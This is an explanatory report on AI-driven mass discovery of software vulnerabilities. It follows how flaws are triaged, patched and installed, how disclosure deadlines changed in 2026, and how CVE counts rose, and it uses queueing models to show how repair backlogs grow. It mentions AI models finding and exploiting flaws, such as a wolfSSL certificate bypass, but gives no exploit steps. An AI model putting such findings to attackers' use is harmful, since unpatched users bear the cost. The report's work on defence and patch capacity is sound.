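# Whether defenders can repair software fast enough when AI finds flaws in bulk

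## How a software flaw is found, repaired and patched

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break its security, such as by reading private data or taking over the machine. Large programs nearly always contain some. Fixing one takes several groups of people who mostly don't know each other. Someone finds the flaw, someone checks that it is real, the people responsible for the program write a repair, and everyone who runs the program installs the repaired version. Each machine remains vulnerable until it has that version.

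In 2026, AI systems made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but the rest of the work did not speed up as much. How much this matters depends on how the stages fit together, which is easiest to see by following one flaw through them.

### From a mistake in the code to a confirmed report

wolfSSL is an open-source library, meaning code that anyone may read and build into their own software, and billions of devices use it to encrypt their connections. One of its jobs is to check certificates, the credentials by which a website proves its identity. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the company Anthropic, found a way past that check. An attacker could have forged a certificate and put up a fake bank website that no customer could tell from the real one, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May. The flaw now has a patch and the catalogue number CVE-2026-5194.

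The flaw arose when a programmer wrote or changed the checking code, and nobody noticed. Such oversights are common. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April announcement of the same project, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models latent flaws, those that exist but that nobody has found, as a pool that new code, upgraded components and drifting configurations keep refilling. Faster discovery can empty that pool only if the program has stopped changing.

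The discovery of flaws used to be limited by a shortage of skilled researchers, who read code by hand or fed programs malformed input until something crashed. Projects offered money to attract them. AI has eased that shortage, and the main difficulty is now triage, which means checking that a reported flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding who handles it and when. In Anthropic's programme, an outside security firm usually reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity. Someone then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the project. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the rate-limiting step on its public dashboard. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports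 for six projects.

The maintainer then triages the report again. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing one report takes hours to days. Better reports take longer, and some describe a real bug that is not a security problem. People running the same AI tools also send in the same findings. Stenberg adds that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed a flaw. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, doubts that outsiders can do much of this work for maintainers. He argues that without an existing relationship of trust, reading strangers' reports is about as much work as reading an AI model's raw output.

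Many maintainers are volunteers, so their spare time often limits how fast flaws are repaired. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools add review work while many projects lack reliable funding. In a Linux Foundation survey covered by *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches, which suggests that curl's quick fixes are not typical.

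### From a patch to an installed patch

A patch is the repaired code that a maintainer or vendor (the company behind a product) releases. Developers usually repair the main branch, the copy of the code they are working on, but users run older released versions, so somebody has to carry the repair back to each version still in use. The researcher Roi Nisimi searched for repairs that had reached a main branch but not a release, which he calls backport gaps. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, remarks that such a search used to be very hard and is now very easy. It is presumably easier for attackers too.

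Patching takes extra steps when the flaw is in a library. Other companies build the wolfSSL library into their products, so a device maker has to add the repaired version to its own software, test the result and release an update before the device's owner can install the fix.

Then the work passes to the organisations that run the software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out the steps. Staff rank the patch against other patches, schedule it, download it, confirm that nobody has tampered with it, and test it. They install it, restart the machine if necessary, fix whatever broke, and verify that the patch took effect. Much of the delay is waiting for permission. Some machines can be restarted only during a monthly maintenance outage. In a heavily regulated sector, the manufacturer may have to test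 and certify the update first, and a customer who installs it before then may void the warranty. Products that the vendor no longer supports will not receive a patch.

An organisation in a hurry can cut testing more easily than any other step. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw but raises the risk that the patch itself will stop the business. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Apple within about a week. US officials blamed the push to fix flaws, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Former security officials gave a similar warning to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. The research chief of Downdetector, a service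 that collects outage reports, instead saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, as Gioino reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026). The cause of those outages remains in dispute, but the way rushed patches can cause outages has long been well understood.

### Two backlogs

Flaws pile up in two places along this route. The repair backlog holds flaws that a vendor or maintainer has yet to patch. The installation backlog holds released patches that the organisations running the software have yet to install. The CERT Coordination Center, which has helped researchers and vendors handle flaws for decades, draws the same boundary in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which separates the disclosure of a flaw from the "vulnerability management" that deployers do afterwards.

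The repair backlog includes flaws that maintainers have not yet heard about. Anthropic and its partners have confirmed many flaws that nobody has yet had the capacity to report.

The repair backlog counts flaws, while the installation backlog counts vulnerability instances, each of which is one flaw on one machine. When wolfSSL's developers released their patch, they removed one flaw from their repair backlog and added a very large number of instances to installation backlogs elsewhere. So a vendor that releases twice as many patches also gives its customers twice as many to install, unless it installs them itself. Cloud providers often can, because they run the software they make, but makers of hospital equipment mostly can't.

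Releasing a patch also ends most of the secrecy around a flaw, because a careful reader can work out from the patch what was wrong with the old code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a patch a roadmap to the bug. The paper uses "N-day" for a flaw that is already public but patched on only some devices, and "patch gap" for the period in which attackers can exploit the devices that remain unpatched. A count of patched flaws therefore overstates safety. Anthropic gives this warning about its own figures, since a fix that a project has released may still be missing from most machines.

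### Catalogue numbers, scores and deadlines

A CVE is the public catalogue number for a disclosed flaw. The 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double that of 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which are flaws that attackers have already used. For example, CVE-2026-45659, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, has a CVSS score of 8.8, and CISA put it on the KEV list with a three-day deadline for federal agencies, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Many repaired flaws have no CVE, CVSS score or KEV listing, since maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing any notice.

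A zero-day is usually a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, but Anthropic uses the word for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. Its "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" were therefore newly discovered flaws, not attacks.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publication warns users and keeps the vendor from delaying indefinitely. The usual wait is 90 days from the report, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* instead gives vendors 90 days for a repair and sets publication of the details for 30 days after the patch. This "90+30" rule is modelled on that of Project Zero, Google's team that looks for flaws.

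Both Project Zero and Anthropic changed their disclosure rules in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the vendor patches it. The period will fall to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and to 30 from 3 January 2028. Under the earlier 90+30 rule, a flaw patched on day 10 became public on day 40, and one patched on day 89 became public on day 119. Under the new 90-day rule, both would become public on day 90, so users would have 50 more days to install the first patch before the flaw is published, but 29 fewer to install the second. Silvanovich thinks delaying publication after a patch does little to protect users, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once.

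Anthropic disagrees on that point, at least in practice. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, but keeps a 30-day delay between a patch and the full technical details. Anthropic says it shortened the window because models can now help write fixes and a second finder is increasingly likely to discover the same bug. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress and a 7-day target for flaws under active attack. It also commits Anthropic to agreeing on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large batch of flaws, which eases the load on maintainers but leaves some flaws unreported for longer.

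A shorter deadline does not increase a vendor's capacity to repair flaws, so if the vendor is already working as fast as it can, more flaws will become public before their patches exist. Vendors told Silvanovich this. They also worried that a harsh deadline would push milder flaws ahead of worse ones reported through another route, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it would stop trying. Project Zero responded with the gradual schedule, which assumes that vendors can speed up within about a year.

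### April 2026 and the claim about repair

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but, through Project Glasswing, gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering. It wrote that month that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, which partly reflects how new the findings were. But by 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629.

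By May, Anthropic had concluded that the speed of checking, disclosing and patching flaws now limits progress in security, as the speed of finding them once did. The stronger claim to be tested is that, during a jump in AI capability, who gains depends on how fast defenders repair flaws, not on how fast anyone finds them. Repair here has to cover both the flaws awaiting patches and the patches awaiting installation, since an uninstalled patch protects nobody. Attackers gain if the number of flaws they can use on running machines goes up, and defenders gain if it goes down.

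If attackers and defenders can run similar models, a flaw that one side finds will probably be rediscovered by the other before long. Finding it first gives a defender only a head start, which is useful only if the patch is installed before that time runs out. Once repair capacity is full, extra discoveries lengthen the queue. Faghani describes this as a shift from a discipline constrained by search to one constrained by repair capacity. He uses a mathematical model and a simulation to show what would follow if discoveries outran repairs, but he does not establish how often they do.

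Defenders might fall far behind on repairs and still prevent most attacks. Valsorda suspects that attackers, like defenders, have many candidate flaws and no quick way to tell which ones work, although an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers may also ignore most of the backlog, in which case its length is a poor measure of danger and the order of repair matters more than the rate. Organisations can also switch off a vulnerable feature or isolate a machine without waiting for a patch, which could be enough to hold off most attacks.

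## What happens to a queue when work arrives faster than it can be done

The claim that repair capacity decides who gains rests partly on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The theory goes back to the early 1900s, when the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out what share of calls a telephone exchange would lose. Later researchers applied it to post offices, motorways and hospitals. In software repair, the jobs in the queue are flaws, and triagers, maintainers and the staff who install patches work through them.

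Each stage of this work has an arrival rate, λ, the number of flaws entering it per week, and a capacity, μ, the most it can complete per week. Its utilisation is ρ = λ/μ, so a stage that receives 90 flaws a week and can complete 100 has a utilisation of 0.9. Wu (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Queuing models*, calls a queue stable if its long-run average backlog and delay are finite. This requires ρ to be below 1.

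### Little's law

The backlog, the arrival rate and the time that flaws stay open fit together in a simple way:

average backlog (L) = arrival rate (λ) × average time in the system (W)

A project that receives 20 reports a week and keeps each open for 15 weeks on average will have about 300 open at once. This follows from Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. If a team counts its open flaws every week for T weeks, the counts add up to a total of A flaw-weeks, where one flaw-week is one flaw staying open for one week. Dividing A by T gives the average backlog, and dividing A by the number of flaws, N, gives the average time each flaw stayed open. Since N/T is the arrival rate, A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), which is Little's law. Little explains that the law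 works because anyone standing in a line is also accumulating waiting time, so one total gives both averages.

Little's law holds exactly through a surge because its proof doesn't require a steady flow or a particular order of repair. When flaws are still open at the end of the period, Little's version for that case counts only the waiting that falls inside the period, so a project with a growing backlog will calculate an average that is shorter than its newest reports will actually wait. Little writes that people who use his law are measuring, not forecasting.

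### Long delays with capacity to spare

When a repair stage has spare capacity, a queue forms only because arrivals or repair times are irregular. If flaws arrived at even intervals and each took the same time to repair, none would have to wait. The simplest random model of this irregularity is the M/M/1 queue, in which the Ms stand for "memoryless" arrivals and repair times and the 1 for a single server. Memoryless arrivals mean that the chance of a new report in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one came. Similarly, the chance that the current repair will finish in the next hour is the same however long it has already taken.

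Wu derives the average delay from the fact that, in the long run, the backlog rises from n flaws to n + 1 as often as it falls back. If P(n) is the share of the time that the backlog is n, then λP(n) = μP(n + 1), so each longer backlog is ρ = λ/μ times as likely as the one before it. The shares add up to 1, so P(n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ and the average backlog is ρ/(1 − ρ). By Little's law, the average time a flaw spends in the system is this backlog divided by λ, which equals 1/(μ − λ).

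The average delay in this model therefore depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ. If defenders can repair 100 flaws a week and 90 arrive, the average flaw takes 0.1 week from arrival to repair. If 99 arrive, it takes a full week. A 10 per cent increase in arrivals makes the delay ten times as long, although the repair work still takes only a hundredth of a week per flaw on average.

| Arrivals per week (capacity 100) | Average backlog, M/M/1 | Average weeks in the system, M/M/1 | Average weeks in the system with very uneven repair times |
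|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 95 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 99 | 99 | 1.00 | 4.96 |

A maintainer with nothing to do on Tuesday can't save those hours for Friday, when six reports come in at once. After a burst like that, the backlog shrinks only as fast as spare capacity allows, and at 99 arrivals a week another burst will usually come before it has cleared.

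Real repairs vary much more than the M/M/1 model allows. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, studied single-server queues whose utilisation is just below 1, without assuming memoryless arrivals or service. Lecture notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, present the resulting approximation as a product of utilisation and variability:

average wait ≈ average repair time × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2

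Here c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and c_s is the same ratio for repair times. Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. If a few very hard repairs raise c_s to 3, the variability term rises from 1 to 5 and the wait becomes five times as long. The table's last column comes from this calculation. Flaws that arrive in batches, as AI findings often do, raise c_a, which has a similar effect. Because the terms multiply, variability adds the most delay when there is the least spare capacity. If repair times are heavy-tailed, their variance may be too large for the formula to give a usable estimate.

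Kingman also found that near full utilisation, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so about one flaw in 20 waits more than three times as long as the average.

A bigger team's queue also grows as the team nears capacity, though the team can run closer to its limit before waits become long. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with $1/(1-\rho)$ scaling* (Li and Goldberg, 2017) proves an upper bound on the queue for any number of servers, and that bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). For example, if 100 people each repair one flaw a week on average, with memoryless arrivals and repair times, a flaw waits about 0.02 weeks for a free repairer when 90 arrive each week. It would wait 0.09 weeks for one very fast repairer with the same total capacity. At 99 arrivals a week, the wait for the team is about 0.9 weeks, almost as long as for the single repairer.

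### Why the steady-state formulas fail in a surge

All these delay formulas describe a steady state, the long-run pattern that a queue settles into if its arrival rate and capacity never change. A queue has no steady state while arrivals exceed capacity. With 200 arrivals and a capacity of 100 a week, 1/(μ − λ) gives an impossible average delay of minus 0.01 week. Wu describes the long-run averages of an unstable queue as "meaningless". Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, points out that an overloaded team can still protect a small class of urgent work from long delays by doing it first.

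Planners sometimes try to keep using the formulas by dividing time into short periods and treating each as steady. MIT's *Time-Dependent Analysis of The M/M/m Queueing System*, a section of a standard textbook by Larson and Odoni, describes a classic study that did this for toll booths. It says the method breaks down when rates change too quickly or when demand exceeds capacity in even one period. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Approximate queuing analysis* says that solving real problems with classical theory takes "heroic assumptions" or a simulation, and that both tend to give the wrong answer.

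The formulas can mislead even after arrivals fall back below capacity, because a queue with little slack takes a long time to reach its steady state. In the M/M/1 model, the effect of the starting backlog fades over a typical time of 1/(√μ − √λ)². With a capacity of 100 a week, that is about four weeks at 90 arrivals a week and about 400 weeks at 99. A team at 99% utilisation would need years of steady conditions before the table's one-week average applied to it.

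Software flaws also break the assumption that jobs arrive independently at a constant average rate. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in open-source projects. The flaws came in bursts, and the pattern changed over time, so the researchers had to fit their model separately to successive stretches of the record.

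Capacity may not stay fixed either. In Faghani's model, triage gets worse at ranking flaws once its load exceeds its capacity, so serious flaws end up waiting behind minor ones. This is a plausible assumption, not a measured result. Hurried patches that fail and come back as new work would also use up capacity when a team is already overloaded.

### Following the average flow

A simpler model suits a surge better. The transportation engineer Gordon Newell distinguished unpredictable queues, which form by chance at any hour, from predictable ones, which form every rush hour because demand exceeds capacity. He held that most of the theory deals with unpredictable queues, although most of the queues that matter are predictable, a view endorsed in other lecture notes from the Technion. A surge of AI-found flaws may not be predictable in timing or size, but as in a rush hour, most of the backlog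 comes from overload rather than chance.

The fluid model ignores chance and treats work as a liquid flowing into and out of a tank. Zychlinski (2025), in *Applications of Fluid Models in Service Operations Management*, gives the equation for constant rates:

q(t) = q(0) + (λ − μ)t, or zero if that would be negative

The backlog at time t is the starting backlog plus λ − μ for every week that has passed. *Graphical analysis II* (Wu, 2026) shows this by plotting the running totals of arrivals and departures on one graph. The vertical gap between the curves at any moment is the backlog. The horizontal gap is how long a job waits if the team works in order of arrival, and the area between the curves is the total delay.

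Ignoring chance is reasonable when the numbers are large. If flaws arrive independently, the random variation in a count is about its square root, so ten weeks at 200 a week bring 2,000 flaws, give or take 45. Oliver and Samuel used this approach in the early 1960s to plan mail sorting, where about 70% of letters arrived within a four-hour period. According to Zychlinski, their plan cut letter delays in a large US post office by 25%.

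### A ten-week surge

Suppose a team can repair 100 flaws a week and normally receives 90. For ten weeks, a new AI model raises arrivals to 200 a week, so the backlog grows by 100 a week and peaks at 1,000. When arrivals return to 90, the team can reduce the backlog by only 10 a week, so it needs another 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to clear it.

Plotted over time, the backlog forms a triangle whose area is the total exposure, ½ × 1,000 × 110 = 55,000 flaw-weeks. Only 5,000 of those accumulate during the surge, and the other 50,000 accumulate afterwards, when news coverage has faded and arrivals look normal again.

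With a capacity of 120 throughout, the backlog would peak at 800, clear in about 27 weeks and add up to about 14,700 flaw-weeks. A fifth more capacity would therefore cut the exposure by 73%. The peak would be only a fifth lower, so most of the gain would come from clearing the backlog faster afterwards, with spare capacity of 30 in a normal week instead of 10. For the same reason, extra capacity would still help a good deal if it arrived late.

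| | Capacity 100 | Capacity 100, then 120 once the surge ends | Capacity 120 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak backlog | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Weeks to clear after the surge | 100 | 33 | 27 |
| Total exposure, flaw-weeks | 55,000 | 21,700 | 14,700 |
| Average wait while the backlog lasts, weeks | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Longest wait, weeks | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

The waits assume that the team fixes flaws in order of arrival. They are much shorter than the time the backlog takes to clear. A flaw that arrives at the peak has 1,000 others ahead of it, and the team fixes 100 a week, so it waits 10 weeks. Little's law gives the same average wait. At a capacity of 100 a week, the average backlog over the 110 weeks is 500 flaws and the average arrival rate is 100 a week. Dividing the first by the second gives an average wait of 5 weeks.

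The steady-state formula, 1/(μ − λ), would have left out nearly all of this delay. Over three years that include the surge, arrivals average about 97 a week, which is below capacity, so the formula gives a delay of about a third of a week. The fluid model gives an average delay of 3.6 weeks over the same three years.

Writing S for the arrival rate during the surge and D for its length in weeks, the general formula is:

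exposure = ½ × D² × (S − μ)(S − λ)/(μ − λ)

Exposure grows with the square of the surge's length, so a 20-week surge would cause four times as much, or 220,000 flaw-weeks at a capacity of 100. The spare capacity, μ − λ, is in the denominator, as it was in the M/M/1 delay, so the result is very sensitive to the arrival rate after the surge. If arrivals settle at 95 a week instead of 90, clearing the peak from the 10-week surge takes 200 weeks. At 100 or above, the backlog never clears. A forecast of the backlog therefore depends at least as much on later arrivals as on the surge itself.

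Researchers can estimate the fluid model's error. In *Queues with time-dependent arrival rates. II*, Newell compared the model with a random queue in a rush hour, where arrivals climb above capacity and fall back. He reports that the average backlog peaks when arrivals drop back to capacity, as the model predicts, but that the peak exceeds the predicted one by a fixed amount. The extra backlog builds up around the moment when arrivals first pass capacity, and it is smaller when arrivals rise steeply.

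The date the backlog clears is less certain than its peak. *A queueing model with independent arrivals, and its fluid and diffusion limits* (2012) shows that this date approximately follows a normal distribution. If arrivals and repairs both vary as independent random counts, a rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 15 weeks for the 100-week estimate and 3 weeks for the 27-week estimate. Burstier arrivals would increase both standard deviations.

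Zychlinski warns that fluid models can be inaccurate when a system is neither heavily loaded nor large. A volunteer who gets three reports a month is far too small a system for such a model. For the larger team in an ordinary week, the fluid model gives a backlog of zero, while the M/M/1 model gives 9. That difference would hardly matter in a backlog of 1,000, but here it is the entire backlog.

### Several stages in a row

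Repairing a flaw involves triage, then patching, then installing the patch. A stable stage passes work on as fast as it arrives, as course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) illustrates for two M/M/1 queues in a row. An overloaded stage passes work on only at its own capacity, so the slowest stage sets the output of the whole line. LibreTexts' *Queueing and Traffic Flow* explains that a motorway traffic jam forms upstream of the bottleneck, and flaws likewise pile up in front of the stage that can't keep up.

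The same ten-week surge shows what happens when only one stage gets faster. Suppose that triage can handle 100 flaws a week and the patch writers 95, and that all the flaws are real. Triage passes on 100 flaws a week until it clears its own backlog in week 110. The patch writers' backlog therefore grows by 5 a week and peaks at 550 in week 110, long after the surge has ended. It clears in week 220.

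Suppose an AI tool doubles triage capacity to 200 flaws a week. Triage keeps up with the surge, so the patch writers receive the full 200 a week. Their backlog peaks at 1,050 in week 10 and still clears in week 220. The tool moves the backlog from triage to patch writing, but nobody receives a patch any sooner because the patch writers complete 95 a week either way. Total exposure across both stages is therefore 115,500 flaw-weeks whether triage is slow or fast.

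Raising the patch writers' capacity from 95 to 100 would do far more, cutting the total to 55,000. Raising it beyond 100 would not cut the total further, because triage would then be the slowest stage. Investment in repair has to shift to whichever stage is slowest, which is hard when different organisations run the stages and none of them can see the whole process.

Whether the backlog builds up before or after triage still matters, because defenders can rank confirmed flaws or switch off the affected features, but can't do either with unchecked reports. Faster triage may therefore reduce attacks even if no patch arrives sooner.

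A slow later stage can also hold up an earlier one. Zychlinski describes systems with blocking, in which a worker who finishes a job but can't hand it on stays occupied by it. If four of ten triagers are each holding a confirmed report that no maintainer has time to accept, only six are checking new ones. Adding maintainers would then speed up triage too. Whether this happens with software depends on how much work a waiting report needs. Triagers are partly blocked if they have to keep retesting a report as the code changes, but not if they can send it off and move on.

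Anthropic's pipeline may already have more than one bottleneck, since both its human reviewers and some of the maintainers who receive its reports are struggling to keep up. Where maintainers are already behind, faster review would mainly lengthen their queue. Weekly counts are harder to compare across stages once installation is included, because one patch can mean millions of vulnerability instances to fix. Utilisation still allows a comparison because it measures each stage's load against its own capacity.

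## How many flaws AI adds, and whether the surge ends

The arrival rates in those examples were hypothetical. Real rates are hard to determine because "the number of flaws AI has found" can mean the candidates a model reports, the flaws someone has confirmed, the CVEs published, or the flaws present in one organisation's systems. These counts often differ tenfold or more.

### Four counts of flaws

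A candidate is only a model's suggestion that software has a flaw. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May 2026, and that reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 serious ones they had checked, or about 91%. The rate may be lower among the milder candidates.

Many confirmed flaws never get a CVE of their own. In February, Anthropic and Mozilla spent two weeks searching Mozilla's Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They found 112 issues, and 22 received CVEs, according to the security company Intel 471. For a later Firefox advisory, Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* lists 3 CVEs credited to Anthropic, against a claim of 271 flaws. Some of those bugs may pose no security risk, and Mozilla often groups many memory errors under one CVE. Sonatype, which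 sells software-security tools, argued that Anthropic's talk of "thousands" of flaws was inflated unless its CVE count rose about fifty-fold. That test would work only if nearly every real flaw got its own CVE.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November. By then, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws to maintainers.

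Vendors usually publish a CVE together with its patch. The CVE total therefore mostly counts flaws that are moving from the repair backlog to the installation backlog, not those still waiting for a patch. If the total doubles, vendors must have released roughly twice as many patches.

An organisation is exposed only to flaws in the software it runs, although each flaw may be on thousands of its machines. Many organisations don't know what software they run. In *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco's security research unit Talos, Dontje (2026) recalls the 2021 flaw in log4j, a software library that nearly every company had in its systems but most inventories didn't list. Defenders had to find out whether they used log4j before they could plan a response.

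### The 2026 figures

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The lower count averages about 308 a day, 2.3 times the 2025 rate. In October, *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that VulnCheck's forthcoming research would show discoveries at twice the level of a year earlier. The November totals are consistent with that report.

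Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

The pace of disclosure seems to have risen again in the autumn. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, cites an analysis by the researcher Jerry Gamblin that found nearly 50% more disclosures in the first half of the year than in the first half of 2025. If disclosures in 2025 were spread evenly, that makes about 36,000 by the end of June. Adding Google's figures for July and August gives about 57,000, which leaves about 40,000 for the eleven weeks to mid-November, or more than 15,000 a month. This estimate is rough because the three sources may use different counting methods, but the increase is too large for small differences in method to explain.

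Microsoft's monthly releases followed a similar course. The company fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month before June, by Talos's count. It fixed a record 622 in July, according to Hendrix and Faler, and Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Some tallies put the July total at 570. Counts often differ in whether they include outside components, such as the Chromium code in Microsoft's Edge browser. That may explain the gap, which is small compared with the increase since June.

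The mix of flaws has changed too. Google's researchers found fewer low-risk flaws, more moderate-risk ones and more that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance (remote code execution). Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that about half of the AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution. Flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. They still made up only 3% of the total.

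Trend Micro, however, found that the share of CVEs rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew. Both findings can be right, since a risk rating and a severity score measure different things. If the critical share halves while the total doubles, the number of critical flaws stays the same. So an organisation that patches only critical flaws may have faced a much smaller increase than the total suggests.

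### How much of the rise comes from AI

Estimates of AI's share vary widely. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about 3% of the total for those months. But Josh Bressers, who works at the same company, said in November that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

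Part of the difference is timing, since the largest increases came after June. The rest is probably due to flaws that were found with AI but not credited to it. VulnCheck's 1,061 came from its own record of Anthropic's findings and from a tracking project at Berkeley, but researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI to find a flaw, so the 3% is a minimum. Bressers's "majority" is an expert's judgement, and he gave no count to support it.

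Another approach is to estimate how many CVEs would have been published in 2026 anyway. The total grew by about 20% between 2024 and 2025, from roughly 40,000 to 48,000. At the same growth rate, 2026 would have had about 58,000 CVEs, with 50,000 of them by mid-November. The actual count by then was at least 97,000, so about half of the year's CVEs are above the earlier trend. January's total of 5,045 was close to that trend, and the excess built up later.

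AI may not account for all of the rise in CVEs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a report that also pointed to numbering authorities (the organisations entitled to issue CVEs) clearing their backlogs, GitHub publishing more security advisories, and the growing amount of software. Earlier changes in reporting had large effects. In 2024, the maintainers of Linux began giving CVEs to thousands of fixes carried back to older versions, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. The Stack quotes Gamblin as saying that the mix of numbering authorities had also "shifted dramatically" away from the major vendors by the end of 2025.

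These earlier changes can't explain much of the doubling, because the 2025 total already included them. New reporting practices could account for it only if they started or spread quickly during 2026. Counting only established organisations reduces the effect of such changes. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, does this for 21 notable organisations. They published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Another version of the analysis (Epoch AI, 2026) gives about 1,550. These organisations had long been publishing CVEs, so newcomers to the system didn't cause the jump. Emberson cautions that the spike may have causes other than easier discovery. For example, the announcement may have frightened companies into searching harder or clearing old reports.

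According to Intel 471, the AI security firm Aisle reported that its system had found all 12 zero-days fixed in the January 2026 patch for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so people had already had many chances to find those flaws.

The strongest counterargument is that forecasters thought 100,000 CVEs possible before Mythos Preview existed. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) called 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible" for 2026, with an upper bound near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). But 100,000 was towards the top of its range, and by mid-year FIRST expected only about 66,000. AI probably caused most of the excess, since the timing fits and the increase was so large at long-established vendors, but its exact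 share can't be calculated from public data.

### A pool that drains and refills

Whether the surge lasts depends on where the flaws come from. If AI is finding old flaws, it will eventually run short of them, whereas new flaws can keep arriving indefinitely. Faghani combines the two in an equation for U, the number of flaws in the latent pool:

change in U per year = creation − discovery − removal by other means

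Removal by other means covers flaws that disappear without anyone noticing them, as when a developer rewrites or retires the code. Discovery is k × r × U, where r is the chance that people would find a given flaw in a year without AI and k is the speed-up from AI. For example, if people find a tenth of the pool each year and AI makes them three times as fast, they find three-tenths a year at first.

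Only some discoveries need repair. If θ is the share that do, the repair queue receives θkrU flaws a year, and it starts to grow when this exceeds capacity, μ. Faghani defines the critical speed-up as the value of k at which that happens:

critical k = μ/(θrU)

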